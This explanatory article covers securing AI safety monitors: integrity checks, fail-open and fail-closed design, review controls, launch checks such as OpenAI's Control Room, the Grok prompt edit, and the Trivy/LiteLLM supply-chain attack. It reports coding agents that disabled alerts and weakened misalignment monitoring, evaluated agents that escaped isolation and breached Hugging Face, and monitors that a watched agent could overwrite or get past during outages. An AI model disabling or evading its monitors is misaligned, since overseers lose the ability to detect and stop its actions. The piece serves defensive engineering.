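# Securing an AI safety monitor: integrity of its code and data, patching, and protection against attack

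## What has to be protected in a safety monitor

A safety monitor is the layer around a foundation model that checks what the model receives, writes and does. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data, and people use them for many tasks, from answering questions to running commands on a computer. The monitor consists of classifiers, fixed rules, thresholds, logs, alerts and the code that connects them. Its central component is usually a guard model, a second trained model that judges whether to allow a text or an action.

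A safety monitor is itself software, with source code, settings, weights (the numbers that training produces), training data, suppliers and an update channel. A change to any of these can weaken the protection while the foundation model goes on working as before. In security engineering, integrity means that code, data or weights have not changed without authorization. A monitor can lose its integrity without anyone noticing, because few users will report that a filter has stopped working, whereas customers complain within minutes when a shop's payment page breaks.

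### One request, from prompt to alert

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the safety monitor in Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. A set of classification models first scores the user's prompt in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) at four levels of severity. If the score reaches a level that the settings block, the customer gets an error instead of an answer. Otherwise, the foundation model writes a reply, and the classifiers score that too. With streaming, the user sees the text as the model produces it, so they have already received the earlier segments when the filter cuts off the rest.

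Guards can also sit inside the model's computation while it runs, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails for language models. The survey sorts guards by method into fixed rules, trained classifiers and language models that act as judges.

When the foundation model is an agent, which carries out tasks by issuing commands, checking its output means checking its actions. Many production agent systems have a second language model review each proposed command before it runs, as *Tether* (2026) notes. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checked actions after they had happened. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that over five months the monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories, the records of what an agent did in a task. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none from real use reached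 the highest level. Two named teams reviewed the alerts. People therefore looked at no more than about one case in 10,000. They relied on the system to pick out those cases, and if an alert failed to arrive, they could not tell that it was missing.

An alert also has to lead to action. Once Microsoft confirms a pattern of abuse, it emails the customer, usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, and can suspend their access.

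Every point on this path has something that a person or a program could alter:

| Part | Where it sits | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | In each check and between them | Skip a check or ignore its result |
| Settings and thresholds | Input, output and action checks | Let more severe content through |
| Guard-model weights | Input, output and action checks | Put a weaker model behind the same name |
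| Training data | Upstream of the weights | Teach the next guard model to pass what it should stop |
| Dependencies | Libraries, outside classifiers, blocklists | Run a supplier's fault inside the monitor |
| Update channel | Between developers and running machines | Carry a bad change to every machine at once |
| Logs | After each check | Erase the record that investigators need |
| Alert routes | Between the log and the human | Send warnings to an address nobody reads |

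A monitor's settings need closer scrutiny than they usually get. Microsoft lets customers choose the severity at which its filter blocks content, and with special approval they can choose "No filters" or "Annotate only". Under "Annotate only", the classifiers still score content and attach labels to each response, but the filter doesn't block anything. Switching to this setting leaves the weights and code unchanged, and a dashboard that counts labels would not show that blocking had stopped.

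### Deceiving the guard and changing the monitor

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its rules. Some jailbreaks work because the guard model misjudges them, even though no one has tampered with the monitor. The damage extends to that input and others like it, the text stays in the log, and the fix is a better guard model.

A change to the monitor itself can affect more requests than an input that deceives it. If someone raises a blocking threshold, every later request gets a weaker check, whoever sends it, and the error rates developers measured before the change no longer apply. But changes to the monitor are easier to check for than deceptive inputs, because a computer can compare the running copy of a file with the approved version bit by bit, whereas nobody can list in advance all the inputs that might deceive a guard model.

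In data poisoning, the distinction between supplying inputs to a monitor and changing its weights is less clear. An attacker plants inputs that later end up among the training examples, and training on them changes the weights.

### Where unwanted changes come from

An outside attacker can tamper with a safety monitor, for example by stealing a developer's password and editing a threshold. Unwanted changes can also come indirectly, through suppliers. OpenAI (2025) lists, among the tools behind its real-time detection of child sexual abuse material, a classifier called Safer from the organisation Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. These tools presumably make the monitor more effective, but they also mean that a break-in or mistake at another organisation can alter what it catches.

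Insiders don't need to break in because they already have the permissions they need. The same people also make honest mistakes, which may well be more common than deliberate attacks. For example, an engineer who is authorized to change a setting might type the wrong value or ship an update that crashes.

The monitor also has to be protected from the system it watches, because coding agents edit software and the monitor is software. In its September 2026 account of preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI treats a model's unauthorized actions, with no malicious user involved, as a separate source of harm, and wants safeguards that detect and contain them quickly. Defenders of the monitor need to know whether the agent's account can write to the monitor's files, which is sometimes the case. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the model-based monitors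 of two widely used coding agents and found that one stored its verdict where the watched agent could write.

No single defence covers all of this. A locked-down build server keeps outsiders away but does little to prevent a colleague's careless mistakes. A second reviewer will catch many of those mistakes, but probably not a flaw that a supplier introduced.

### Anderson's reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of checkpoint for half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one machine. Earlier defences were meant to keep strangers out, but Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who already has legitimate access and can run his own programs, which is close to the position of a coding agent today.

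The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach another program, a file or a device, the reference monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. Anderson attached three requirements to whatever mechanism implements it:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

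If the second requirement is not met and some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. The third requirement matters because the system's security depends entirely on the mechanism. If nobody can establish that the mechanism works in every case, there is no basis for certifying the system.

Anderson applied the requirements to a real product, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the confinement lapsed while the operating system did work on the user's behalf, so the machine did not always invoke the check. Treating the whole operating system as the reference monitor would answer this objection, but the monitor would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely.

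Engineers later used the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware, firmware and software on which a system's security depends. "Trusted" means that one has to trust it, whether or not it deserves trust. A fault in any part can defeat the protections in the rest, so designers try to keep the base small. A safety monitor has a large base, which includes the guard model's weights, the program that runs them, the operating system and chip drivers underneath, the threshold file and the build server. Anyone who can change any of these needs the same scrutiny. Anderson had also worried that a manufacturer's maintenance staff or a doctored compiler could leave a "trap door" in the system, so the report called for gathering the security functions into one or a few modules, written by cleared people in a secure environment.

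### How a guard model measures up

Whether a system always calls its guard model depends on the surrounding code and configuration. Microsoft excludes audio models such as Whisper from its content filter, so requests to those models go unfiltered without any tampering. Engineers can close such gaps with ordinary methods, mainly by routing every request to the foundation model, and every call from the model to its tools, through the check.

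Protecting a guard model's weights does not fully protect its judgment. Read-only storage and separate accounts can protect the weights file well enough, but the model also reads text written by the system it watches, and any word of that text may influence its verdict. Li and colleagues point out that such a monitor is separate from the agent but still exposed to the agent's data.

A guard model fails the verification requirement outright. One with a billion weights has more than 3,000 times as many weights as GCOS III had instructions. The larger problem is arguably that nobody can say what a single weight is for, as a programmer can for an instruction, and nobody has an exact definition of "harmful" against which to prove the whole network correct. In an audit against Anderson's three criteria, Li and colleagues found that rules written into an agent's prompt meet none of them, while checks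 outside the model can meet the first two. They rated any monitor whose correctness depends on a model as only partly verifiable.

Testing remains an option, but it has known limits. If a guard model catches all of 3,000 independent harmful test cases, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate (the share of harmful cases it lets through) is below about 0.1%. That bound holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test set, and an attacker draws them differently. Anderson wrote that "tiger teams", who broke into computers to test them, can reveal flaws, but that the system's security is still unknown when they find none.

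A second assurance comes from verifying the parts that are not neural networks. *Tether* describes a monitor for command-line agents, with a policy engine verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The verified policy compiles directly into the running monitor. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) relies on a small gate instead. The gate checks every tool call without using a model, and it always gives the same answer to the same string. It also avoids the delay of consulting a model. According to the paper, this delay is why model-based guards are limited to conversation and do not check every tool call.

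These designs come much closer to what Anderson asked for, but they do a narrower job. Operators can use a rule to decide whether an agent may write to a certain folder, but they still need the guard model, a network they cannot verify, to judge whether three paragraphs of chemistry amount to dangerous advice. They can make the code around the model small and checkable. This code calls the model, compares its score with the threshold and acts on the result.

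The last assurance is that the guard model now running is the one that passed the tests. Its operator can establish this even if nobody can prove the model correct, mostly by using two old tools.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters, for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. Two files could in principle share a fingerprint, but nobody has found a practical way to produce such a pair. An operator therefore records the hash of the tested weights, computes it again before loading them, and refuses to start the monitor if the two differ. Someone who can replace both the file and the stored hash will still pass the check, and a matching hash doesn't show that the original file was any good.

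A digital signature ties a file's hash, or fingerprint, to an approver. The approver holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes the file's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The operator therefore needs a trustworthy copy of only the public key, rather than of every hash. Model signing applies this method to model weight files. A signature does not help if a thief has the secret key or if the approver signed a faulty file. An outdated version's signature remains valid, so the system should also check the version number.

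### When the monitor stops answering

Hashes and signatures protect a running monitor, but it will eventually crash, overload or lose its network connection. Its designers must decide in advance what happens to traffic while it is unavailable. *Countermind* (2025), which proposes a layered defence for language models, describes two options. A fail-closed system blocks requests until the check is working again, putting security before availability. A fail-open system skips the failed check and continues processing requests.

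If a service receives 10 million requests a day and its monitor is available 99.9% of the time, about 10,000 requests a day arrive while the monitor is unavailable. A fail-open monitor lets all of them through unchecked, and a fail-closed monitor refuses all of them.

Whether failing open or failing closed is worse depends on who sends the requests that arrive when the monitor fails. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that the guard model misses 5% of harmful requests. On an ordinary day, it lets through about 500 of 10,000 harmful requests. If the monitor is available 99.9% of the time and fails at random, failing open lets through about 10 more, while failing closed turns away some 9,990 harmless ones, so failing open looks reasonable. But failures are seldom spread so evenly. The same availability allows a single outage of almost nine hours in a year, during which more than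 3.6 million requests arrive. If the monitor fails open, anyone who notices the outage, or causes it by overloading the monitor, can use it to get harmful requests past the filter.

Microsoft's filter fails open. If it is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes with the usual success code, and the response includes an error marker showing that it was not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this marker. An application can make its own part of the system fail closed by discarding every response that contains the marker, but this depends on the developer knowing to check for it.

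*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes the opposite choice, in a filter that keeps confidential data from leaking through coding assistants. The filter blocks if the classifier does not reply within 10 seconds, if there is a network error, or if the reply cannot be parsed or contains an unrecognised decision. The paper justifies this on the grounds that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. But the inconvenience can be considerable. When Li and colleagues fed five kinds of failed reply to each of two deployed monitors, all ten trials ended in a block after one to three minutes of retries. An operator who often faces such blocks and delays will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

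Failing closed is easiest to defend where one miss does permanent damage and the user can wait, as with deleting data, sending money or running unknown code. Failing open can be justified where refusal is dangerous, or where a miss does little harm and people can find it later in a log. A crisis support line, for example, should probably keep responding if its profanity filter crashes.

Some systems must block actions when a check fails but still be able to respond to an emergency. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, rejects ordinary actions whenever a signature is invalid, information is out of date or the checking software throws an error. Because a robot that can do nothing may also be dangerous, the design permits a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force or calling for human help, under a separate and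 narrow policy. It also forbids the robot's controller from carrying out the model's raw command when the authorization program has crashed. A monitor's owners have to protect and test error-handling code, where such a bypass would be, even though that code rarely runs.

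## Changes made without proper review: xAI in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026

Unlike a crash, an employee's edit to a settings file may produce no error message or other sign of a fault, and the software keeps running with the new setting. This happened in May 2025 at xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers users' questions on the social network X.

### xAI's unreviewed prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before every conversation with a model. xAI said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept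 talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Users on X reported the strange replies, and by the next day Grok seemed to be working normally, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. xAI posted its explanation on Thursday, 15 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had by then investigated and reversed the edit. xAI did not name the person responsible or disclose the wording of the edit. Grok produced its own version of the wording, but a language model can easily generate false text of this kind.

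xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and its statement conceded that someone had gone around it. So the review was a rule for employees, and there was some route by which an unreviewed prompt could still reach the live service. In Anderson's terms, the system did not always invoke the check. Nor was this the first such edit. xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder noted, and had blamed that one on a former OpenAI employee.

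According to IT-Online, xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that anyone could comment on each change, add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers.

Of these measures, only the enforced review would have stopped the edit. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a bad instruction only if Grok's servers load the published text, and an employee who skips the review could presumably skip the publication too. The round-the-clock team shortens how long a bad edit does damage.

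A system prompt tells a model how to behave, whereas a monitor checks what the model did. The incident is still relevant to monitors in one respect, because one person could change a short piece of text that governed how a widely used system behaved. Many of a monitor's settings are just as short. A blocking threshold may be a single number, and a list of alert recipients may be two lines.

People outside xAI noticed the Grok edit because the replies were public and far off topic. If someone had instead raised a filter's threshold, ordinary users would have had no reason to complain.

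### The remedies OpenAI announced

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had weakened an internal monitoring system during two internal coding tasks (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). OpenAI's remedies address the same weakness as xAI's enforced review and go further.

OpenAI first updated its rules for reviewing changes. It already required a check called Auto-Review for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and the reviewer was supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the reviewer now has specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring, which looks for models acting against their developers' intentions. A specific rule is easier to apply because the reviewer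 no longer has to decide whether a monitoring setting counts as a security measure. If the reviewer is itself a language model, though, it is open to Li and colleagues' objection that people can verify it only in part.

The other two remedies depend less on anyone's judgment at the moment of the change. OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case for every type of job that runs on its computers, such as a training run or an evaluation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A monitoring safety case would presumably have to establish which monitor watches that type of job, what the monitor can see, who receives the alerts and how quickly they must respond. OpenAI will automatically terminate any job that has no safety case or does not meet the terms of a valid one, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their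 own guardrails*.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported that the guidelines call for several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case, and for any one of them to be able to veto the run. A majority vote would let the others overrule a single objector. Because the managers in charge of a run also want it to finish, the guidelines hold them accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

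A safety case can still be wrong, and the field has little practice in writing them. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automatic termination guarantees that an approved safety case exists, but the quality of its argument depends on the reviewers.

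### Named owners and two-person approval

Such remedies rely mostly on long-standing software engineering controls, which an organisation can apply to a monitor one at a time.

The first step is to list the files where a change could weaken the monitor: the thresholds, the blocklists, the alert recipients, the guard model's version number and the code that calls the model. Each file gets named owners, usually two or three so that someone is available when one is on holiday. The code repository then blocks any change to a listed file from being merged until an owner has approved it. The list of owners needs the same protection, since anyone who can edit it can make themselves an owner.

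Two-person approval adds the requirement that someone other than the author approve each change. If 50 engineers can edit a threshold file without this rule, a thief who steals any one of their passwords can change the threshold. With the rule, the thief needs an owner's account and a second account, and a second person has a chance to catch careless mistakes. The approval should apply to one exact version of the file, identified by its cryptographic hash. Otherwise the author could get approval for a harmless edit and then add another line.

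If an engineer's coding agent writes a change and the same engineer approves it, the record may show two names even though only one person has reviewed the change. The rule therefore has to require approval from a human other than the one who directed the agent. Review by a second agent is a useful extra check, but two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

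Reviewers also approve small changes without much thought. Raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 alters one character, and a tired reviewer may not question it. Showing the effect next to the edit helps. Suppose the build server runs 1,000 known harmful cases through both versions and reports that the old setting misses 50 and the new one misses 300. A reviewer could then see that the change should be questioned, even without understanding the scoring scale.

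These measures protect only the copy in the repository. If an administrator can also change a threshold through a control panel on the live system, the approval process is optional, which was xAI's problem. The live monitor should load its settings only from the approved copy.

### Separate permissions for a change and its tests

Tests are a fair check on a change only if the change's author cannot alter them. An engineer under pressure to pass a failing build may be tempted to relax the tests, and an automated system told to make them pass may relax them too.

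*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for repairing software vulnerabilities that uses separate permissions to handle this problem. One AI agent, the exploiter, writes a small program that demonstrates the vulnerability. A second agent, the patcher, edits the software until the demonstration fails. The exploiter then attacks the repaired version, and each new attack that works becomes a permanent test that the final repair must pass.

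Both agents work on the same project, and each could cheat. The exploiter could weaken the software to make it easier to attack, and the patcher could delete the tests. A third program, the orchestrator, prevents both. It saves a copy of the source code before calling the exploiter, and undoes any edit the exploiter makes outside the test folder. It also saves the tests before calling the patcher, and restores any that the patcher changes or removes.

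The orchestrator also runs the tests itself instead of relying on either agent's report of the result. It records one of three outcomes: the attack worked, the software blocked it, or the run was inconclusive because of a timeout, a failed build or a missing file. An inconclusive run earns no credit, because if it counted as a success, the easiest way to pass would be to break the test setup.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tried the system on 101 known vulnerabilities. In 41 runs, the exploiter found another working attack after the patcher had blocked the first one, so a system that stopped at the first passed test would have accepted 41 faulty repairs. On a separate set of attacks that neither agent had seen, the average share blocked rose from 78.1% with a single repair attempt to 84.7%, while the cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09. These figures measure the whole design. Every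 configuration had the same guards on its files, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would have tampered with the tests without them. The argument for the guards is that a test means little if the person or program it judges can rewrite it.

In a safety monitor, the engineers who tune the guard model would have no write access to the test cases or the scoring program. A second group would own the tests and have no write access to the monitor. When both have to change, for example because the company has redefined prohibited content, the test owners should change the tests first, in a separate edit with its own approval, and the engineers should then update the monitor. The three-way result is also worth copying, so that a change is put on hold if the test machine crashes.

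### A launch check that refuses unmonitored work

Review protects a monitor's files, but the monitor can't detect misbehaviour in a job that never connects to it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reported that the company had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors running, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the point where the agents had left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. Nobody has published an independent check of OpenAI's reconstruction, but even if the timing were off by a day, the alert would still have come before the breach.

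A launch check makes monitoring a condition of running at all. OpenAI announced a system of this kind, Control Room, in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) set out the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code registers with Control Room and names an approved safety case.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. The job attaches this identifier to each request it sends to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
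4. The engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission, and only then produces output.
5. If a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped, and the engine refuses the job's next request.

The job's own code may keep running after a stop, but it gets nothing more from the model. OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because researchers write and constantly change the code of individual jobs, while the engines have a few uniform code paths (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). This placement is close to Anderson's advice, and the people and agents who write the jobs do not have to remember to call the check.

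A stop can take up to 35 seconds to work because the engines store recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. An agent that issues a command every two seconds could issue about 17 more in that time. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. When OpenAI announced the system, this fail-closed mode already covered research on frontier models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also searches continually for models started outside the system, which is necessary because a launch check cannot block a job that bypasses it.

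All the evidence that Control Room works comes from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* pointed out that the company has released no independent test results and no figures on how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms. A job's code also names its own safety case, so someone has to confirm that the case matches the work. A safety case written for processing data would do little to show that an agent with access to a company's servers is safe.

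### Noticing that a monitor has gone silent

A launch check confirms that a job had permission to start. The monitor may still stop reporting an hour later, and the lack of alerts would look the same as if there were nothing to report.

Counting alerts helps only when the monitor has been silent for a long time. The OpenAI monitor described earlier produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, or between six and seven a day. If they arrived at random, a day without any would occur about once in two years, so it would be a reason to call the engineers. But more than half of all two-hour periods would have no alerts even if the monitor were working. Many of the alerts also came from OpenAI's own tests and probably arrived in batches, which would make days without alerts more common.

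The better method is for the monitor to send a short report at fixed intervals, such as every minute, even when it has found nothing. A second program, running on a different machine under a different account, raises an alarm when several reports in a row fail to arrive. The second program has to raise the alarm because a monitor that has crashed cannot send one. Anyone who can edit the monitor should not be able to edit the second program, for the same reason that a patcher should not be able to edit its tests.

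Regular reports prove that a monitor is running, but not that it still classifies items correctly or that its warnings reach anyone. To check both, operators can send planted test cases with known right answers through the live monitor. If they choose cases that the approved guard model reliably catches, one miss is enough to justify an investigation. The test should cover every stage from the input to the screen of the person on duty, because a change to the list of recipients could stop warnings from arriving while every earlier stage still worked.

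The last step in monitoring is for a person to respond to the alert. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that a training run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, as IT之家 reported. The run would then pause even if the alert went to an abandoned mailbox. The guidelines also recommend keeping transcripts of agents' actions in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express, so that investigators can reconstruct events from an unedited record.

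### When a fix cannot wait

Engineers who run live services have a fair complaint that review can delay urgent fixes. Suppose the guard model starts blocking every request at 3 a.m. and the only approver wakes at nine. A service with 10 million requests a day would block about 2.5 million of them in those six hours. The delay is just as serious if a new kind of jailbreak is spreading and the fix is ready but unapproved. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety cases and other new requirements slow the release of models.

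Many urgent fixes need no new approval. The quickest repair for a bad change is usually a rollback to the previous version, which someone has already reviewed. xAI ended its incident by restoring the old prompt. An on-call engineer can safely roll back a change alone, provided the system offers only versions that nobody has since withdrawn for a security flaw. A round-the-clock team such as the one xAI announced could also provide a second approver at night.

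For the remaining cases, an organisation can allow emergency changes that expire. One authorised engineer makes the change alone and records a reason, and the system immediately notifies the file's owners. If a second person approves the change within, say, 24 hours, it becomes permanent. Otherwise, the system restores the last approved version. Staged rollout, in which an update goes to a small share of machines first, can limit the damage if the fix is faulty.

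If an emergency change closed a hole, letting the change expire automatically reopens it, possibly on a Sunday night. So it makes sense for the time limit to depend on whether the change loosens or tightens the monitor. A change that loosens it, such as raising a threshold or exempting a customer, should lapse within hours. A change that tightens it can stay in force longer while the system sends the owners increasingly urgent reminders, but not indefinitely, because a filter that blocks too much also does harm.

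People who merely find review tedious will also use the emergency route. To limit this, the engineer who made an emergency change cannot renew it, and coding agents never hold the credentials for making one. Owners should also check how many emergencies each team declares per month, because a team that declares two a week, rather than two a year, has stopped reviewing its changes.

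## A compromised security scanner: Trivy and LiteLLM in March 2026

An organisation that reviews every change to its own monitor can still run code that outsiders have altered, because most monitors, and the tools that test and publish them, depend on outside packages. In March 2026, attackers took over one such tool, the vulnerability scanner Trivy, and used it to steal credentials. With some of these, they published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that many companies place between their applications and their AI models.

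### How the attackers got into Trivy

Trivy is an open-source program, maintained by Aqua Security, that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Developers usually run it in a build pipeline, the series of automated steps that tests, packages and publishes their code. On GitHub, many of them install Trivy with a small helper program called setup-trivy and run it with another called trivy-action.

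The attack began in late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and obtained a privileged access token, which works like a password for programs, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Trivy's maintainers disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but they took several days and did not revoke all the old ones at once. They later explained in an advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), that an attacker who still held a valid token could have used it to copy the new credentials.

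StepSecurity's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (2026) noted that the attackers struck again on 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, less than three weeks after the first takeover. They published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of trivy-action's 77 version labels, and all seven of setup-trivy's, to code that stole credentials. A pipeline that requested one of these versions now received different code than it had the day before. The ordinary scan still ran after the theft, so developers saw the output they expected.

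Trivy's team identified the attack about three hours after it began. On 22 March, the attackers used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software.

### From the scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their pipeline as a security check. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three weaknesses that let the attackers exploit this. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a particular version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy only needed to read code, but it could also read those credentials.

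On 24 March, the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, 13 minutes apart, to PyPI, the public registry where most Python developers get packages. They bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, and the source code on GitHub stayed clean. Both versions contained a program that collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. In 1.82.8, the program ran whenever Python started, even if LiteLLM wasn't in use.

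The discovery owed a good deal to luck, because without a bug in its code the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. At the research company FutureSearch, a code editor plug-in had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The bug made the malware launch copies of itself until an engineer's computer crashed, as FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes. The engineer investigated the crash, and FutureSearch alerted PyPI.

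Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put it at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gave 2 hours and 32 minutes, about half of which passed before the first user reported the problem. PyPI runs the registry, and its download figures also support the longer time. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 downloads, even if all of them were malicious.

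| Malicious item | Available from (UTC) | Available for |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action, 76 labels | 19 March, about 17:43 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy, 7 labels | 19 March, about 17:43 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | About 3 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | About 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) or about 40 minutes (LiteLLM) |

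The number of victims is less certain. One build server can download the same package many times a day, so the count of 119,000 downloads does not show how many users were affected. The security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected about 2,500 organisations, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), but it cautioned that it had reconstructed this exposure and that others needed to verify it. Another firm, Hudson Rock, linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The two figures are close, but they may be based on the same stolen data. SC Media also cited over 430,000 build pipelines, whereas SOCRadar described about 434,000 files from pipelines, and one pipeline can produce many files.

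### Why attackers choose security tools

Kiran Raj, a researcher at Endor Labs, pointed out in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* that security tools run in places likely to hold valuable credentials. A scanner also starts automatically with every build, and it has to read most of what it checks. Developers have little reason to look closely at a security tool that keeps producing normal results. The attackers, whom researchers identified as a criminal group called TeamPCP, compromised tools from a second security company, Checkmarx, on 23 March.

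A safety monitor is an attractive target for much the same reasons. It runs on every request, reads confidential prompts and replies, and often holds credentials for other systems. Its security also depends on the tools used to build it. Trivy was never part of the software that LiteLLM's users installed, but it still belonged to LiteLLM's trusted computing base.

### What LiteLLM has to do with a safety monitor

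LiteLLM lets an application use models from several companies without separate code for each. The application sends all its requests in one format, and LiteLLM passes them to the right provider. A company can also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a central server that handles the requests of all its applications. The gateway is a convenient place to attach a safety monitor because developers don't have to add the checks to every application.

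LiteLLM lets customers attach their own checks, which it calls guardrails. These run close to the keys the gateway uses to access providers. On 18 March, six days before the malicious releases, LiteLLM (2026) reported a fault unrelated to the attack. If a customer's guardrail returned the whole request as part of its result, LiteLLM could write the keys in that request to its logs in plain text, where anyone with access to the logs could read them.

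Both malicious versions had the attackers' code in the gateway's main server file. The investigators reported stolen credentials and did not report any change to a guardrail. But malicious code running in the same process as a guardrail can generally read what the guardrail reads and change what it returns. The attackers could therefore have interfered with a monitor, though they apparently wanted only credentials.

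A thief with one of the stolen keys can bypass the customer's monitoring, because a model provider normally accepts any request with a valid key, whether or not it came through the customer's gateway. Only the provider's own checks then apply. After a second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, the thieves were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours to see which AI models they could reach, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Where a provider allows it, customers can limit this risk by restricting each key to the gateway's network address.

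### Replacing every exposed credential

On 1 March, Trivy's maintainers had the first chance to stop the chain of compromises. If they had revoked all their old credentials before issuing new ones, nobody could have used an old token to copy the replacements, but releases and automated tests would have stopped until the new credentials were in place.

LiteLLM's developers could also have prevented the malicious uploads by replacing their PyPI credential in time. Aqua had published guidance for users on 20 March. Malicious versions of Trivy were available until about 01:40 UTC on 23 March, so unless LiteLLM's pipeline used a stored copy after that, the attackers had the publishing credentials at least 33 hours before they used them. Desimone (2026), in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, blamed slow replacement of stolen credentials for the spread from Trivy to LiteLLM and then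 to Telnyx, another Python package.

The replacement has to cover everything the malicious code could have read. Aqua advised users to treat every secret an affected pipeline could access as stolen. For a safety monitor, that would probably include the keys for the foundation model, the alert system and the log storage, as well as the credentials for publishing updates.

### Knowing which components are in use

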